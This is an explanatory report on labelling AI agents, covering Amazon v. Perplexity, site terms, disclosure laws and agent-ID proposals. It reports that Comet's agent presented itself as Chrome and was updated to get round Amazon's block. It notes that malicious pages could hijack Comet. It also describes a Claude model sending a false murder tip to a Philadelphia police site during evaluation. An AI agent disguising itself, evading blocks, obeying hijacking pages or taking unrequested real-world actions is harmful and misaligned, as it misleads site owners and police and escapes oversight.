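Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop in the user's own Amazon account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example in the User-Agent header, and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that followed both rules could not buy anything, so labelling a shopping agent does not give its operator access to purchases at Amazon.

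Amazon's lawyer gave the company's version of events in a letter to Perplexity dated 31 October 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent working in customers' accounts and identifying itself as Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and blocked the agent when Perplexity refused. The letter alleges that, within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block.

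Amazon argues in the letter that identification would let it monitor agents and restrict those that put customers' data at risk. This matters because researchers had shown that malicious web pages could hijack Comet. Amazon also argues that agents make shopping worse, saying that Comet's agent might not pick the best price and didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

Perplexity answered that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. It called Amazon's legal threat "bullying" in a blog post quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it. Perplexity had good reason to expect a block, because Amazon added a rule that November against ChatGPT-User,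 which OpenAI names openly, as Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical blog post, defends Comet's use of Chrome's name. Vivaldi and Brave, also built on Chromium, do much the same so that pages work properly. The post also points to a commercial motive for Amazon's position, since an agent can skip the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to display.

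In its letter, Amazon demands that Comet stop presenting itself as Chrome and that Comet's agent identify itself. Putting the name "Comet" in the User-Agent header would satisfy only the first demand, because the name would appear on every request from the browser, including those of a customer who shops by hand. To satisfy the second, Perplexity would have to mark the requests or clicks that the agent causes.

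### What the courts decided

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney called it a close question but ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended that order during the appeal, according to Retail Insight Network. Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) were among the groups that supported Perplexity in the appeal, in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

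On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the judges traced the messages:

1. The browser on the user's computer fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
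4. The assistant carries them out in the browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user "accesses" Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

Amazon had argued that the assistant stops working when it loses its connection to Perplexity, so the user can't be acting alone. Educated Guesswork replies that this depends on where the model runs. If Perplexity shipped a smaller model inside the browser, the assistant would keep working without the connection, and Amazon would probably object just as much. But the post also weakens the court's reasoning. A company could send commands through a user's browser that the user never asked for, so the origin of the traffic doesn't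 show who is directing it.

The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access", leaving other claims open, and did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes a footnote in his comment at the end of McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). In it, the judges add that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users. If Alice's agent identified itself as Chrome while shopping at Amazon, Alice might be the one who had broken the terms, even though she did not choose what the software put in its headers.

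The ruling also gives operators a reason to run their agents on users' devices, the design that is hardest to label. In light of the ruling, Wilson Sonsini advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. The ruling probably gives less protection to remote agents such as Meta's Muse, which contact sites from the operator's cloud.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court's latest ruling, on 10 September, left the August decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). A contract claim suits Amazon's demand for labels better than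 a hacking claim does, because Amazon's terms explicitly call for identification.

### What large sites' terms allow

Site owners are still working out what they want from agents. In *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways*, Manic (2026) describes the problem as an agent doing things on a customer's behalf that the customer would not do. Manic reports that three businesses each responded to it differently in October.

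Amazon's treatment of Meta's agent Muse shows that a label alone might achieve little. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, and people using it to shop saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's terms. Constantin reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse and that Meta declined. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords without seeing them.

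About three weeks later, Meta began signing some of Muse's requests, though the timing doesn't show that Amazon's block was the cause. A signature would address Amazon's complaint about identification, but an Amazon spokesperson also said that such applications should respect a business's decision about "whether or not to participate". A reliable signature would make it easier for Amazon to enforce a refusal.

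United Airlines' new Rule 6.J.6 bars AI agents from buying tickets, seats and upgrades, even when the traveller approves each step, according to Rijo (2026) in *United bans AI agents from buying its tickets, seats and upgrades*. The rule also covers travel agencies' tools, though an AI system may still show fares. *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (CBS News, 2026) reports that United cites security and the risk of breaking federal rules.

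Delegation tokens and payment mandates would not help here, because United's rule applies whether or not Alice approved the purchase. United makes exceptions by written permission, and its terms still let search engines index public pages (Southern, 2026, *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*). A signature would be useful to an operator with permission, because United could then tell that operator's agent from the others.

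Amazon and United therefore give operators without permission little reason to label a purchase. An honest operator would not use either checkout, and one willing to break the terms would do better without a label. Terms give operators a reason to label only if they let a labelled agent do something that an unlabelled one can't.

### What the law requires

Two disclosure laws come close to covering Alice's agent, but neither requires a label on an ordinary booking.

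Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If Alice's agent books a ticket on a French railway's website, software handles the HTTP request and the booking form, so nobody at the railway interacts with the agent. The duty would apply if the agent opened a live chat with one of the railway's staff, but a header would be a poor way to meet it because the employee would never see it.

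The same article also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable format. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. A long complaint that an agent wrote and pasted into a form could well fall under this rule, but the word "Lyon" in a destination field is too short to hold a mark. A mark on the complaint would show the railway that AI wrote it, but not who ran the agent.

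California's bot disclosure law has applied since 1 July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law's definition of a "person" includes companies, so a company that owns a site might count as the person misled even if no human reads the request. But an agent that orders a ticket its user wants isn't deceiving anyone about the order, even if its User-Agent header identifies it as Chrome. The law also defines a bot as an account whose activity is almost all automated, which doesn't describe an account that the agent's user also uses. The law would much more clearly cover an automated account that posted fake hotel reviews to win bookings.

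The US government has so far worked on voluntary standards for agent identity. NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and asked for comments by 2 April. The paper proposes a project to show how organisations could apply existing standards, including OAuth, to the agents they use. That could help a company control agents on its own systems, but the rail company is dealing with Alice's agent, which belongs to an operator it may never have heard of.

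### The policy case for agent IDs

Alan Chan and co-authors made an early and detailed case for labels in the 2024 paper *IDs for AI Systems*. They propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, and letting anyone who deals with that instance look up information about it. A user could check whether the system has a safety certificate. After an incident, an investigator would know whom to investigate, and someone facing a malfunctioning system would know whom to ask to shut it down. They think IDs are most justified where a system can do a lot of harm, for example when it moves money or contacts people.

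The paper also predicts that businesses and governments will create demand for IDs, because they could require one from any agent that deals with them. Such a requirement gives operators a reason to label their agents only if agents with IDs are then served. Amazon required agents to identify themselves to use its store, but an agent that did so still couldn't check out.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, Chan and another group of co-authors place IDs within a larger set of shared systems outside the agents themselves. They compare these with HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP on which online shopping depends. The systems would link actions to agents and the people responsible for them, shape how agents deal with others, and help people detect and undo harm. Developers have since built parts of this:

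| Proposal | Closest mechanism so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An ID for each instance | Web Bot Auth signatures | One key can cover every copy of an agent |
| Information about the agent | Signature Agent Cards, still a draft | The operator writes the card, and nobody has to check it |
| A link to the responsible person | OAuth tokens that name user and agent, and AP2 mandates | Many sites and agents don't use them |
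| A way to report incidents | The contact address on a card | The field is optional |
| A way to undo actions | Refunds and cancellation periods | Each site sets its own |

Developers have made the most progress on identifying operators, which needs little more than a key and a web address. Chan and colleagues wanted IDs for individual instances so that an investigator could find one agent among many. Work on these instance IDs has advanced the least, and they also pose the greatest threat to users' privacy.

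### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported on the case, and the police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, dated 9 October, describes the wider problem of actions that Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work.

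A signed request could have shortened that delay the most, because it would have linked the tip to a key on Anthropic's domain, and the police could have contacted the company the same day. An instance ID would then have helped Anthropic find the right test in its logs. A plain company name in the User-Agent header might have prompted a phone call, though a prankster could have written it too.

All of these depend on someone at the police department looking. Spam filters don't read signatures unless somebody programs them to, and staff seldom inspect the headers of a message they have already dismissed. Anthropic was in a better position to notice the tip first, because a daily search of its own records for submissions to government websites could have found it without any label.

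The other labels would have added little. The tip involved no purchase, so there was no payment to mark. No user had asked for a false tip, so there was no request for a delegation token to record. The `agentInvoked` property doesn't name the operator.

A label would not have stopped the model from writing the tip or pressing the button. Anthropic's software would have signed the tip whether it was true or false. The police could have kept this tip out by setting their site to reject signed submissions from AI agents. But that rule would have given operators a reason not to sign, and it would have turned away a real witness who asked an agent for help with the form. A witness who wants to stay anonymous may also avoid an agent whose label could be traced to them.

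Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents a model under test from reaching a police website.
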